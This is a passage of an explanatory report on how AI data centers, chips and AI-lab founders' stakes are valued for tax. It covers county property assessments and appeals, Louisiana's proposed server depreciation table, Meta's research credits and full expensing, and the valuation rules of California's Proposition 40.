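| Income | Rent plus profit from services to tenants | 733 |

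A data center's value under the cost approach depends mainly on whether the power and cooling systems count as real estate, but also on whether the appraiser adds a developer's profit. The *FY2027 Budget* (2026) of Prince William County, Virginia, lists the "entrepreneurial profit" attributed to data centers as one reason the county's assessments rose sharply. In the example, a 15 percent profit on the building and systems would raise the value from $453 million to about $516 million.

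Leased data centers sell for more partly because the buyer also gets the lease. If a tenant has agreed to pay well above today's market rent for 15 years, some of the price is for that agreement. An empty center sells for less because the buyer expects to go months without rent while looking for tenants. Big retailers have long argued that assessors should value an operating store as if it were vacant, which critics call the "dark store theory". States differ on whether assessors should use the actual lease or market rent.

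For the income approach, suppose rent is $120 per kilowatt a month, or $72 million a year. After $18 million of expenses, the owner keeps $54 million, which implies a value of $600 million at a 9 percent capitalization rate. If the owner also makes $12 million a year from technical support and network connections, the same calculation gives $733 million, but the extra $133 million comes from a service business, not the property.

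An AI lab that owns its data center pays no rent, and its income comes from selling access to models. If an assessor applied the income approach to that revenue, the property tax would also cover the value of the lab's software, staff and reputation. The assessor can avoid this by using the rent an outside tenant would pay for the data center.

Virginia law requires localities to value data center fixtures that count as real estate at cost less depreciation, not by the income they generate, according to Virginia State Budget's *Real Property Tax* (2026). Under that rule, a locality would value the power and cooling systems in the example at $360 million, however profitable the center became.

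### Business value that the county can't tax

Many states exempt intangible assets from property tax, so assessors there must leave out customer contracts, software, brands and the value of a trained workforce. A server that holds the weights of a $5 billion model therefore has the same taxable value as an identical server running payroll software.

The exemption is harder to apply when an intangible asset makes the building useful. In a 2013 case about Elk Hills, a gas-fired power plant that needed emission credits to operate, the California Supreme Court held that the state could not add the cost of the credits to the plant's value. But under the income approach, the state did not have to subtract a share of the plant's income for the credits, because they merely allowed the plant to run.

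A data center's contract for grid power is similar. A building with 50 megawatts available today is worth far more than the same building on a five-year waiting list for power. By the court's reasoning, an assessor could not add a separate sum for the contract but could base the value on the full rent the center earns with power. Fulton's method fits this rule fairly well, as long as the rent it uses doesn't include payment for other services.

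### The appeals near O'Hare

In the suburbs around Chicago's O'Hare airport, data center owners and the assessor disagree mostly about power and cooling systems. Illinois does not tax personal property, which broadly means things that are not fixed to the land or building. If a chiller counts as personal property, its owner pays no property tax on it. Fulton County taxes both the buildings and the equipment inside.

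The Illinois Answers Project and the Chicago Tribune examined 18 data centers in the Chicago area. Their investigation, carried by the Daily Herald as *Data centers near O’Hare win nearly $100M in local tax breaks*, found that appeals and incentives together removed nearly $2 billion of taxable value in three suburbs and saved the owners almost $100 million in tax for the year. The 18 centers still paid nearly $71 million.

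Eleven of the 18 had a county incentive that cuts a property's taxable value by 60 percent for ten years and phases out over two more. In Elk Grove Village, incentives on five data center complexes were worth about $14.5 million. The investigation gives no figure for Northlake or Franklin Park, the other two suburbs. Appeals probably account for most of the $100 million, since Microsoft's alone cut the assessor's estimate of market value by more than $500 million.

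| Data center | Owner's appraisal | Assessor's value | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Northlake | About $250 million | $873 million | About $364 million |
| Digital Realty, Northlake | $56.2 million | $191 million | $61.5 million |
| A center in Elk Grove Village | About $21 million | $70 million | $70 million |

Microsoft's appraiser, Kevin Byrnes, left out almost all of the building's systems at the company's request. David Lehman, who defends valuations for county assessor Fritz Kaegi, started from the 2009 sale price of $182 million and found building permits for at least $650 million of upgrades since. As a check, he estimated a development cost of $5,200 per kilowatt, or $821 million. Some of that equipment may be old by now, so $873 million could be too high, but $250 million is hard to believe for a working data center after so much spending. The Board of Review, a separate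 elected body that hears appeals, chose a figure much closer to Microsoft's.

Geoffrey Propheter, who studies property taxes at the University of Colorado Denver, suggests asking whether removing a piece of equipment would change the value of the real estate. By that test, backup generators and chillers belong in the assessment, because without them the building could not work as a data center.

The appraiser for the Elk Grove Village center called it a "typical warehouse building" and valued it at about $1 million less than the owner had paid in 2016. Lehman pointed out that the property had a $235 million mortgage from 2018. That was 11 times what the owner now said the property was worth, though the lender may have had other security. In this case the board kept Kaegi's value.

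Digital Realty got its reduction through a settlement with the local school district. The district's lawyer said the agreed value of $61.5 million was close to the district's own appraisal. School districts also have a reason to settle because the state's appeal board can take years to decide and then order refunds that schools must pay from their current budgets. Kaegi's office, which had been defending a value three times as high, learned of the deal only after the hearing.

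In *Assessor's Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings* (2026), the Cook County Assessor's Office describes its defense of the assessments as mostly successful. Of the 14 large properties involved, nearly all of them data centers, four got no reduction and another four got reductions of less than 25 percent. The three that settled got reductions of 29 to 68 percent. The office also examined 60 appraisals from earlier appeals and found them 38 percent below market value, but it is a party to these disputes and so not a neutral judge.

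Commercial owners risk little by appealing. Many lawyers work for a share of the savings, and Lehman says appraisers compete for business by promising low values. The board received more than 32,000 commercial appeals for 2025, while Lehman has a staff of three. Data centers are rarely sold and no public database lists their rents, so reliable evidence is also scarce and, Propheter concludes, "everyone can cherry-pick".

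The cost of data center tax breaks to nearby homeowners varies widely. In Northlake, where three data centers make up about 28 percent of the tax base, the average homeowner would save more than $2,000 a year if those centers had no reductions or incentives. In Elk Grove Village, the average homeowner would save only about $33, partly because a special district there puts much of the growth in data center taxes into a village infrastructure fund.

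Local mayors reply that data centers pay more tax than what stood there before. The Digital Realty site in Northlake paid $617,000 a decade ago and more than $2 million last year, even with its incentive. This is a reasonable defense of an incentive if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but a 2018 Upjohn Institute study cited by AJC estimated that 75 to 98 percent of companies would have made the same choice without one. The argument doesn't justify a low appraisal, because the owner gets that after the center is built.

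The values could soon change again. Kaegi lost the Democratic primary to Pat Hynes, who favors a different approach that could lower data centers' taxes, according to *Data center taxes* (Eng, Kaufmann and Shepherd, 2026).

### Louisiana's proposed table for servers

Servers are easier to value than buildings in one respect, because the owner has recent invoices. In states that tax servers, assessors commonly multiply the purchase cost by a percentage that falls each year. Louisiana has tables of these percentages for other industries but none for data centers, so each parish assessor has to decide alone how to value the servers.

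*Louisiana weighs first tax valuation rules for data centers* (Mckendry, 2026) describes a proposal to the state's Tax Commission that would give servers, storage and networking equipment a three-year economic life. The tax column below assumes the parish taxes 15 percent of the value at a hypothetical rate of 100 mills.

| Years after purchase | Value of $1 billion of servers | Yearly tax |
|---|---|---|
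| 1 | $700 million | $10.5 million |
| 2 | $490 million | $7.4 million |
| 3 | $340 million | $5.1 million |
| 4 | $160 million | $2.4 million |

Power and cooling equipment would have an eight-year life. Chemical plant machinery has a 15-year life in Louisiana's existing tables, and $1 billion of it is still valued at about $790 million after four years.

The Louisiana Association of Business and Industry, a business lobby, commissioned the proposal from a consultant, Bob Adair. Adair argues that a server can still work after three years but have lost most of its value, because newer ones do more with less power and space. He concedes that lower values usually mean less tax. Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits companies, argued that firms such as Meta constantly replace their equipment, which would replenish the tax base. Adair agreed that this could happen but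 said nobody should assume it. In mid-July 2026 the proposal was still at an early stage, and the commission expected rebuttals in August.

Whether a company replaces its servers all at once or in stages also affects how steady the revenue is. If a company buys $1 billion of servers at once and replaces them all after four years, their taxable value swings between $700 million and $160 million. If it buys $250 million of servers every year, the value settles at about $423 million. Researchers at the University of Utah warn of a "yo-yo" effect, in which other owners' taxes fall when new servers arrive and rise as the servers depreciate. According to KSL's *New data centers present 'opportunities and challenges' to Utah's tax system*, they expect the largest swings in small rural counties and think phased replacement would help.

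A standard table prevents arguments over individual servers and helps companies and parishes predict future tax bills. But one mistake in the table affects every data center in the state. If a chip shortage kept four-year-old servers selling at half their original price, Louisiana's proposed table would undervalue servers bought for $1 billion by $340 million.

### Cost reports, state appraisers and agreed payments

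Lehman had to piece together Microsoft's spending from building permits. A law could instead require owners to report their construction costs, with penalties for false figures. Pitts has asked Georgia's legislature to let assessors consider the "capital costs of projects", according to AJC's *Fulton audit to see if commercial property owners pay their share* (2026). This would make it difficult to present a $1.8 billion data center as a warehouse. But costs become less useful for valuing a building as it ages, and a Georgia State University professor told the AJC that nobody knows what today's data centers will be worth in five or ten years. It would be better if owners also had to submit their leases and any appraisals they gave lenders, since owners want a high value when they borrow.

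Another option is for the state to value data centers, as many states already do for railroads and utilities. Georgia has 159 counties, and few can afford specialists. Even Fulton fell so far behind in 2026 that it asked a judge for permission to send temporary tax bills. *Why Fulton County is asking a judge for an emergency tax collection* (Dalton, 2026) attributes the delay to a backlog of land parcels rather than to data centers.

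The Georgia Department of Revenue values each utility as a whole, initially giving the income approach a weight of 80 percent and the cost approach 20 percent. The income approach divides yearly cash flow by the company's cost of capital minus expected growth. Suppose the 50-megawatt center produces $45 million a year after tax, its cost of capital is 9 percent and its growth rate is 2 percent. The income value is $643 million, and weighting it with the $453 million from the cost approach gives about $605 million. If the state assumes 4 percent growth instead, the weighted value is $811 million. A state office would have better access to company accounts, but it would still have to forecast growth, and valuing a whole company makes it harder to leave out intangible assets.

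Local governments can also negotiate a payment instead of valuing the property each year. Louisiana's largest data center projects generally have such agreements, known as payments in lieu of taxes, which typically last 20 years or more. Meta's payments for its center in Richland Parish may not change, then, if the state adopts the three-year table. An agreement protects the parish's revenue from falling server values if the company must pay regardless of what happens to the equipment. But the parish negotiates before it knows how large or valuable the site will become.

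Tax abatements in Georgia, by contrast, still depend on the assessor's value. They typically start with a reduced taxable value, which rises in steps to full market value over ten years. A higher assessment therefore raises the tax bill but also makes the remaining discount worth more. In August 2026, Fulton's commissioners urged development authorities to stop granting abatements to data centers. Microsoft was already giving up its abatements in Fulton and Douglas counties, according to *Microsoft works to unwind tax breaks for its metro Atlanta data centers* (Hansen, 2026). The two Fulton abatements were worth an estimated $31.7 million over ten years. Once they end, the county will tax both sites at full market value.

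## Meta's data centers in the federal tax return: write-offs and research credits

For federal tax purposes, Meta reportedly treats its AI data centers as "pilot models", versions of a product built to test whether a design works. This lets it claim a research tax credit on the chips inside. Nobody disputes what Meta paid for the chips, but the credit depends on whether they count as research supplies or ordinary business equipment.

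The New York Times, citing four people with knowledge of Meta's operations, reported on September 30, 2026, that Meta claims the research credit for AI data centers. Meta began doing so two years earlier, according to a summary of the investigation, *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026). It labels chips bound for AI data centers differently from those for its standard data centers. Some of its finance staff doubted that the IRS would accept the approach, but its auditor, EY, approved it and has since pitched it to other companies.

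### From $3.9 billion to $6.6 billion

News reports give different totals for Meta's research credits mainly because they cover different years. The tax note in Meta's 2025 annual report, which edgar.tools reproduces, lists $3.912 billion for 2025. This is the "nearly $3.9 billion" in *Meta Cut Its Tax Bill by Nearly $3.9 Billion Last Year* (International Business Times UK, 2026). Adding about $2 billion for 2024 gives $5.9 billion, probably the basis for the $6 billion in the headline of *Meta told the IRS its AI data centers are experimental* (Collins, 2026). Another $700 million for 2023 brings the total to the $6.6 billion that seven Democratic senators asked Meta about in October, according to *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026).

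These totals include credits for other research, such as engineers' work on software. In a letter quoted in Ehsan's (2026) *Senators Want to Know Why Meta Claimed $6.6 Billion*, the senators say only that "a substantial share" appears to come from data centers. If Meta's other credits had stayed at their 2023 level, data centers would account for about $4.5 billion of the 2024 and 2025 total. The true figure is probably lower, because Meta's other research grew too.

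Meta may not have saved all of this in cash yet. At the end of 2025 it had $7.85 billion of unused federal credits of all kinds. It did not expect to use some of them because of the corporate alternative minimum tax, which sets a floor based on the profits that very large companies report to investors. Gioino attributes Meta's 2 percent effective tax rate for the first nine months of 2026 mostly to Treasury relief from that minimum tax, not to the research credit.

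### What Meta has reserved

Companies must estimate how much of their tax savings might be disallowed in an audit. They leave that amount, called unrecognized tax benefits, out of their reported profits. Meta's unrecognized tax benefits were $16.45 billion at the end of 2025, plus $2.6 billion for interest and penalties. The Times reported $18.74 billion, up 45 percent in two years.

In its tax note, Meta attributes its $18.74 billion reserve mainly to research credits and to transfer pricing with its foreign subsidiaries, but it doesn't say how much comes from each. It mentions research credits first, which doesn't prove that they are the larger part. *Meta Saved Nearly $4 Billion In Taxes Last Year* (Maxwell, 2026) ties the whole reserve to the data center credits, which overstates their share.

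The reserve shows that Meta considers the credits open to challenge, though it does not mean that Meta expects to lose. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each report more than $1 billion a year in research credits, and according to the Times none of them has flagged the credit as a risk.

### The test for a pilot model

Congress created the research credit in 1981. A $100 credit cuts a company's tax by $100, while a $100 deduction cuts it by $21 at the current tax rate. Under the formula most large companies use, the research credit is 14 percent of the amount by which this year's qualifying spending exceeds half the average qualifying spending of the previous three years.

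To qualify for the research credit, a company must be trying to discover technological information, mostly through a process of experimentation. Its costs must also meet the Treasury's definition of research spending. The final rules in Justia's *Research Expenditures* (2014) cover pilot models, which a company builds to resolve uncertainty about a product while developing or improving it. The accounting firm RSM says uncertainty exists if the available information doesn't establish whether or how the company can develop the product, or what its design should be.

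The definition is broad, which helps Meta. A pilot model can be fully functional, and The Tax Adviser notes that a "product" can be something the company uses in its own business. According to the Journal of Accountancy, later use or sale doesn't disqualify the costs, and even costs incurred after production begins can count while uncertainty remains. So a company that builds a new kind of cooling system to test the design can count the cost even if the system works and runs for ten years.

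### Whether a working data center qualifies

The best argument for Meta is that some problems appear only at full scale. Ehsan points out that nobody has solved the cooling, power and networking problems of gigawatt-scale clusters before. A network that works with 1,000 chips may fail with 100,000, so a full test may need all 100,000. Meta declined to tell the Times what made its data centers experimental, but by late October it was saying that they require real experimentation.

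This argument is less convincing for the chips, which Meta buys as finished products from companies such as Nvidia. If a product as a whole fails the test, the regulation reproduced by Tax Notes applies the test to its components. An untried network design might then qualify even if the chips it connects do not. Alex Sadler, a former Justice Department tax lawyer, asked a tax conference about a hypothetical $10 billion data center that does something new: "Is all the cost a research expenditure?"

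The law on the research credit also excludes from research supplies any land or property "of a character" subject to depreciation, and companies normally depreciate servers. The 2014 rules relaxed a similar restriction in the definition of research spending but did not change the law on the credit. In *Prototypes and Depreciable Property*, Moeller, Sadler and Norton (2014) welcomed the Treasury's proposed version of those rules as a significant step forward but warned that it left some questions about prototypes unresolved.

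Meta could reply that it deducts a pilot model as research and so never depreciates it. The IRS could answer that "of a character" refers to the kind of asset, regardless of how the company chooses to deduct it. Meta also keeps its chips, unlike TG Missouri, a car-parts maker that sold its production molds to its customers. In a 2009 case, the Tax Court let TG Missouri claim the research credit on those molds because, having sold them, it could not depreciate them itself.

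Another difficulty is that Meta would probably have bought most of the chips even without the research. In 2012 the Second Circuit appeals court denied Union Carbide a credit for raw materials used in production experiments, because the company would have bought the same materials for ordinary production. Chips that serve users while engineers study the network are similar to those materials. Meta would have a better case for chips it bought only for tests.

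Ehsan suggests the dispute is most likely about the engineers' labor, since the law excludes the equipment. However, the Times reports that Meta claims the credit for the chips, and the size of the increase supports this. At a 14 percent rate, raising the yearly credit by $3.2 billion between 2023 and 2025 would take at least $23 billion more in qualifying spending, which is hard to explain with data center engineers' pay.

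Critics also argue that the claim defeats the purpose of the credit. *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, by ITEP, a research group that favors higher corporate taxes, says the credit should not pay for whatever equipment a technology company needs. James Shannon, the former congressman who first sponsored the credit, says he wanted to encourage investment in people and knowledge. These arguments support changing the law more than they support denying a claim that meets its requirements.

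Meta also treated $4.1 billion in pay from stock options exercised by Mark Zuckerberg as a research expense, and the IRS is seeking $355 million over this, according to Maxwell.

### Deducting $10 billion of chips at once

Even without the credit, Meta can write off the cost of its chips. US companies normally deduct the cost of computers on a five-year schedule, but a July 2025 law permanently allows them to deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in its first year of use, often called full expensing or 100 percent bonus depreciation. This generally covers equipment acquired after January 19, 2025 with a tax life of 20 years or less. Most commercial buildings don't qualify, so companies deduct their cost over 39 years.

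Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips, pays tax at 21 percent and uses a discount rate of 8 percent. It receives each tax saving at the end of the year.

| Year | Saving if deducted at once, $ million | Value today | Saving if spread evenly, $ million | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 1,944 | 420 | 389 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 420 | 360 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 420 | 333 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 420 | 309 |
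| 5 | 0 | 0 | 420 | 286 |
| Total | 2,100 | 1,944 | 2,100 | 1,677 |

The company saves $2.1 billion either way, but getting the full saving in the first year is worth about $267 million more today, or 2.7 percent of the price of the chips. The gain is about $241 million compared with the normal tax schedule, which puts more of the deductions in the early years. A company with no taxable profit has to carry the deduction forward, so a loss-making AI lab gains less than Meta.

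Classifying the same chips as research supplies could be worth more than twice as much. The purchase would add $1.4 billion to the company's credit in the first year but reduce the credit by $233 million in each of the next three, because it raises the average used in the formula. The company also has to give up deductions equal to the credit, which reduces the benefit by 21 percent. The net gain has a present value of about $580 million, if the company's other research spending keeps it above the formula's threshold.

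Immediate expensing means owners and the IRS don't have to argue about how fast chips lose value, but it matters more whether something counts as a building or equipment. In the earlier example of a 50-megawatt data center, the power and cooling systems cost $400 million. If they count as part of the building, 39 years of deductions save tax worth about $26 million today. If they count as equipment, the immediate deduction is worth $78 million. The owner can argue that the cooling system is equipment, because federal rules allow this when its sole purpose is to keep machines at the temperature they need. Near Chicago, classifying the system as equipment also removes it from the property tax roll.

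Ramzanali lists bonus depreciation among the tax breaks funding the AI boom and cites estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025. Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden have proposed denying full expensing to certain AI data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supports ending full expensing for data centers and wants Congress to review the centers' research credits too. The Tax Foundation objects that such proposals would draw arbitrary lines between companies and could push investment abroad. A special rule for AI data centers would also give owners a reason to call them something else, especially if the same servers run both AI and ordinary software.

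### How long chips keep their value

Companies estimate the useful life of their servers for their financial accounts, and auditors review the estimate. Meta raised its estimate for certain servers and network equipment from five years to 5.5 from the start of 2025, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The change increased its reported profit but did not directly affect its regular federal income tax, because the tax return uses a separate depreciation schedule. Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five in the same year, citing the faster pace of AI development. Alphabet and Microsoft had both raised their server estimates from four years to six a few years earlier.

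The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the accounting lives were too long, because AI chips become outdated in two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that customers' experience supported lives of four to six years, and that its A100 chips from 2020 were still in heavy use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said it had found a new customer for some 2022-model H100 chips at 95 percent of the original rental price.

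Both sides have a financial interest in the answer. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, and Nvidia and CoreWeave benefit if buyers and lenders think chips last. Rental prices also give mixed evidence. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of renting its H100 servers by up to 44 percent, less than two years after introducing them. Resale prices are harder to find, because large companies often move old chips to less demanding work instead of selling them.

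Bob Adair's point that a server in Louisiana can still work after losing most of its value also applies to rented chips. Suppose a new chip rents for $3 an hour, costs 40 cents an hour to run, and its rent falls by 35 percent a year. It makes money for five years, but after two years only about a quarter of the total profit is left to earn. An even write-down over five years would still put the chip at 60 percent of its original value. If a shortage limits the fall in rent to 10 percent a year, 52 percent of the five-year profit is left after two years, which is much closer to the 60 percent in the accounts.

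### One chip, several remaining values

A chip bought for $30,000 can have very different values on paper two years later. The lender's figure below is invented.

| Where the value appears | Remaining value | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | $19,100 | Even write-down over 5.5 years |
| Federal tax return | $0 | Full deduction in the first year |
| Property assessment | $14,700 | Louisiana's proposed table |
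| Loan contract | $12,000 | 40 percent of cost in a quick sale |

Each figure serves a different purpose. The accounts spread the chip's cost over its working life, while the tax deduction is meant to encourage investment. An assessor wants the price in an ordinary sale, and a lender wants the price the chip would fetch if the borrower stopped paying. For AI chips, lenders often care more about whether the borrower has long-term customer contracts.

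Meta recorded $15.9 billion of future tax at the end of 2025 because it had deducted assets faster for tax than in its accounts. At a 21 percent rate, this implies that the assets' remaining value was roughly $76 billion higher in the accounts than for tax. The gap was about $52 billion a year earlier. An excess profits tax that measured invested capital from the accounts would therefore give Meta a higher normal profit than one that used the tax return.

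Wyden's proposed excise tax on data centers would exempt older assets according to their share of the original cost, which avoids having to choose a measure of their remaining value (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). If a data center has $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, the tax would fall by 20 percent. An auditor can check those costs against invoices, but a nearly worthless server counts as much as a new one that cost the same.

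## California's Proposition 40: valuing founders' stakes in private firms

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, according to *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026). The measure describes in detail how a state might value a founder's stake in a company that has no share price.

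*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) counts 250 billionaires in the state, with a combined $2.3 trillion in July 2026, and estimates that the tax would have raised about $100 billion. Saez advised on the measure's design, without pay. About two-thirds of the billionaires' wealth is in large holdings of listed shares, which are easy to value. Most of the rest, roughly $800 billion, is in private businesses.

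### The tax and the ban

A health care workers' union, SEIU-UHW, proposed the tax to make up for federal cuts to health funding. It would have applied to people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and had at least $1 billion on December 31 of that year. Real estate they held directly didn't count. The full rate began at $1.1 billion, and someone with $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5 percent. The state constitution caps taxes on intangible personal property at 0.4 percent, according to the valuation firm Stout, so the measure had to amend the constitution as well as the tax code.

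Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new taxes of this kind. It led by 2.6 points when the Associated Press said it was set to pass (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). Billionaires provided most of its funding, about $159 million (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, 2026).

Proposition 42, reproduced in GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*, forbids new state taxes on owning personal property, including business interests and intellectual property, so California can't introduce a state tax on the value of model weights. Taxes already in force in 2025 continue, so counties can keep taxing servers. The ban also covers later amendments to the constitution, so supporters of a wealth tax would probably have to repeal or rewrite the ban first. SEIU-UHW says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature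 does not fund health care.

### How the measure valued a business

The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* starts from fair market value, as the federal estate tax does. For listed shares, it presumes that this is the market price on December 31, 2026. For a stake in an unlisted company, it presumes a formula:

taxable value = (book value + 7.5 × average yearly profit) × percentage owned

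Book value is the company's assets minus its debts, as shown in its accounts. The profit is an average over three years, and a negative average counts as zero.

Two further rules could raise the value of a stake. The owner's share of the company could not be set lower than their share of the votes, and the company could not be valued lower than in any funding round or other sale of its shares within two years of the valuation date. Owners could contest both. The measure also disallowed the usual discount for small stakes, so a 2 percent stake had to be valued at no less than 2 percent of the whole company.

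The formula overvalues some ordinary businesses. Suppose a company has a book value of $10 billion and earns a steady $1 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it is worth about $10 billion, but the formula gives $17.5 billion because it counts the ordinary return on the company's capital in both the book value and the profit.

For a young AI lab, the formula usually gives too low a value. Accounting rules treat most research as an expense, so the weights a lab has trained barely appear among its assets, and a lab that loses money has no profit to multiply. A lab's success can even lower the result. For example, Anthropic recorded a loss on its investors' notes as its stock rose, and that loss reduces book value until the notes become shares.

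### A founder with 2 percent of the shares and 20 percent of the votes

Suppose a founder holds 2 percent of the shares and 20 percent of the votes in a private, loss-making lab. A year before the valuation date, investors valued the lab at $300 billion. Its book value is $40 billion (an invented figure).

| Basis | Value of the lab | Founder's percentage | Value of the stake | Tax at 5 percent |
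|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, by shares | $40 billion | 2% | $0.8 billion | $40 million |
| Formula, by votes | $40 billion | 20% | $8 billion | $400 million |
| Funding round, by shares | $300 billion | 2% | $6 billion | $300 million |
| Funding round, by votes | $300 billion | 20% | $60 billion | $3 billion |

The measure's text would have started from the last row. The recent funding round replaces the formula's $40 billion with $300 billion, and the votes rule raises the founder's percentage from 2 to 20. The founder would then owe tax equal to half the shares' value at the investors' price. Fortune (2026) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, warned about the votes rule in January, using the example of a founder with 3 percent of a company and 30 percent of its votes.

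The founder could have replaced the presumed value with a certified appraisal, but only by showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumed value substantially overstated the stake. The Franchise Tax Board, which collects California's income tax, could have used an appraisal in the same way to raise a value. The founder would have a good case against the votes rule, because the company's charter gives the shares only 2 percent of any dividend or sale. An appraisal would probably have lowered the figure to about $6 billion. To go lower, the founder would also have had to disprove the company's $300 billion valuation.

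Appraisers would have had reasons to favor high valuations. Suppose the founder's appraiser put the stake at $6 billion and the Board later established that it was worth $9 billion. The founder would have underpaid by $150 million, half of the tax on the return. Because that share exceeds 40 percent, the penalty would have been 40 percent of the shortfall, or $60 million, and the Board could also have charged the appraiser up to $6 million. A founder who had disclosed the facts and had a reasonable basis for the figure could escape the penalty. Stout finds no similar protection for appraisers and reports early signs that some national firms would turn the work down. It also notes that the measure never defines "actual value", the test for replacing the formula.

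### The same rule at Meta and DoorDash

The votes rule was more controversial for listed companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.6 percent of Meta but has 61 percent of the votes, mostly through a class of shares that does not trade. His stake was worth about $215 billion in January, so a 5 percent tax on it would be $10.8 billion. Walczak, in *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*, calculates that the tax would be $48.2 billion if the votes rule applied. By the same calculation, Tony Xu, a founder of the delivery company DoorDash, would owe $2.62 billion on a stake worth $2.41 billion.

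The law professors who drafted the measure called this reading false in a memo with Saez, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares of Publicly Traded Companies* (2026). They later promised in an open letter that nobody would pay tax on more than the market value of their holdings, according to Sosa's *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things* (2026). Their main argument was that founders' special shares in a listed company count as publicly traded. Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, accepts that they intended this but replies that the text defines publicly traded assets as ones that trade, and these shares do not trade.

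The drafters probably had the better argument for a company like Meta. Stout considers their case strong when the special shares earn the same dividends as ordinary ones and turn into ordinary ones on sale, because the listed price is then what the owner would get. Walczak's estimates may also be too high even on his own reading. They multiply the founder's votes by the company's stock market value, whereas an unlisted holding would start from the book-value formula, which gives much less for many technology companies. (The rule about recent share sales might have brought the market price back in.)

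A founder of a private lab could not have used the drafters' argument, because the lab's shares have no listed price. The votes rule clearly applied to such companies, and only an appraisal could override it. The rules for valuing a lab's ordinary shares would therefore have differed depending on whether it went public on December 30, 2026, or three days later.

### Why a funding round can overstate a firm's value

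Investors who pay $30 billion for 10 percent of a lab, which values it at $300 billion, often get protections that ordinary shares lack. A common one is a liquidation preference, which lets them recover their money before other shareholders are paid if the company is sold for a low price.

Suppose the lab has an even chance of ending up worth $400 billion or $20 billion. The new investors take their 10 percent, or $40 billion, in the good case and the whole $20 billion in the bad one. They get $30 billion on average, so the price they paid was fair, ignoring the time they have to wait. But the lab is worth only $210 billion on average. The founder's 2 percent brings in $8 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one, for an average of $4 billion. At the funding round's price, the same shares appear to be worth $6 billion.

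Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used the legal filings of 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, to model the value of each class of share. On average, the reported valuation was 48 percent above their estimate of the company's fair value, and ordinary shares were overvalued by 56 percent. By their estimates, 65 of the companies, almost half, were worth less than $1 billion. If the same percentages held for the lab in the example, it would be worth about $203 billion and the founder's shares about $3.8 billion.

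They may not hold for today's largest labs. A right to get money back matters most when a company could end up worth less than investors put in. Counting only its $65 billion round, Anthropic would have to lose more than 90 percent of its $965 billion valuation before that right made a difference. Other terms, such as a promise of extra shares if the company goes public at a disappointing price, can matter at much higher values. A tax authority would need to read the investors' contracts to know how much to subtract.

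Under Proposition 40, the founder would have had to do that work and meet the "clear and convincing" standard. The valuations that companies commission for staff share options, such as KPMG's reports on Facebook, would have been obvious evidence, since they price ordinary shares separately. The two-year window could also have based the valuation on an out-of-date price. If a lab raised money at $300 billion in early 2025 but was worth $100 billion by the end of 2026, its valuation would still have started at $300 billion. For a lab whose value had tripled since its last round, the same rule would have set the floor far too low.

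### What control is worth

Votes have value, even if a given percentage of the votes isn't worth the same percentage of the company. A controlling founder can choose the strategy, refuse a takeover and stay in charge after a bad year. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) finds that the proportion of newly listed US companies with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025, but calls the evidence on the value of these share structures inconclusive.

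The share structure in Anthropic's 2026 filing separates control from ownership unusually cleanly. According to an October 2026 article in Fortune, the seven founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board, which a separate trust elects. The founders could give away 80 percent of their other shares, as each has pledged to do, without losing that vote. Their control ends once the number of founders in the joint company has been below three for 90 days.

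If Proposition 40 had passed and Anthropic had still been private at the end of the year, the measure's votes rule might have treated the seven founders as owning half of the company. At a valuation of $965 billion, with the votes split equally, each founder's stake would have been about $69 billion. If they all lived in California, each would have owed about $3.5 billion in tax. These figures depend on how much of the company's "overall voting or other direct control rights" the founders have when somebody else picks most of the directors, and the measure doesn't explain how to calculate that.

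An appraiser would also have trouble valuing founders' extra votes. Walczak points out that many founders' extra votes disappear when the founders sell their shares, so no buyer will pay for them. Under a strict willing-buyer test, such control could be worth nothing, although its owner might refuse a very large sum to give it up.

Companies sometimes buy control back from their founders. In 2010 the Canadian car-parts maker Magna paid its founder, Frank Stronach, cash and shares worth about $860 million to give up a class of stock that held roughly two-thirds of the votes. As ordinary shares, the stock would have been worth less than $50 million. The payment was roughly a tenth of the company's value, and a tenth of the value of the lab in the example would be $30 billion. But the price depended on how much the other shareholders wanted Stronach to give up control, and another company's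 shareholders might pay nothing. A wealth tax could avoid guessing what control is worth by leaving it out of the valuation and taxing any payment the founder later receives for it. That would undertax some founders, but by less than the votes rule would overtax others.

### Paying tax on paper wealth

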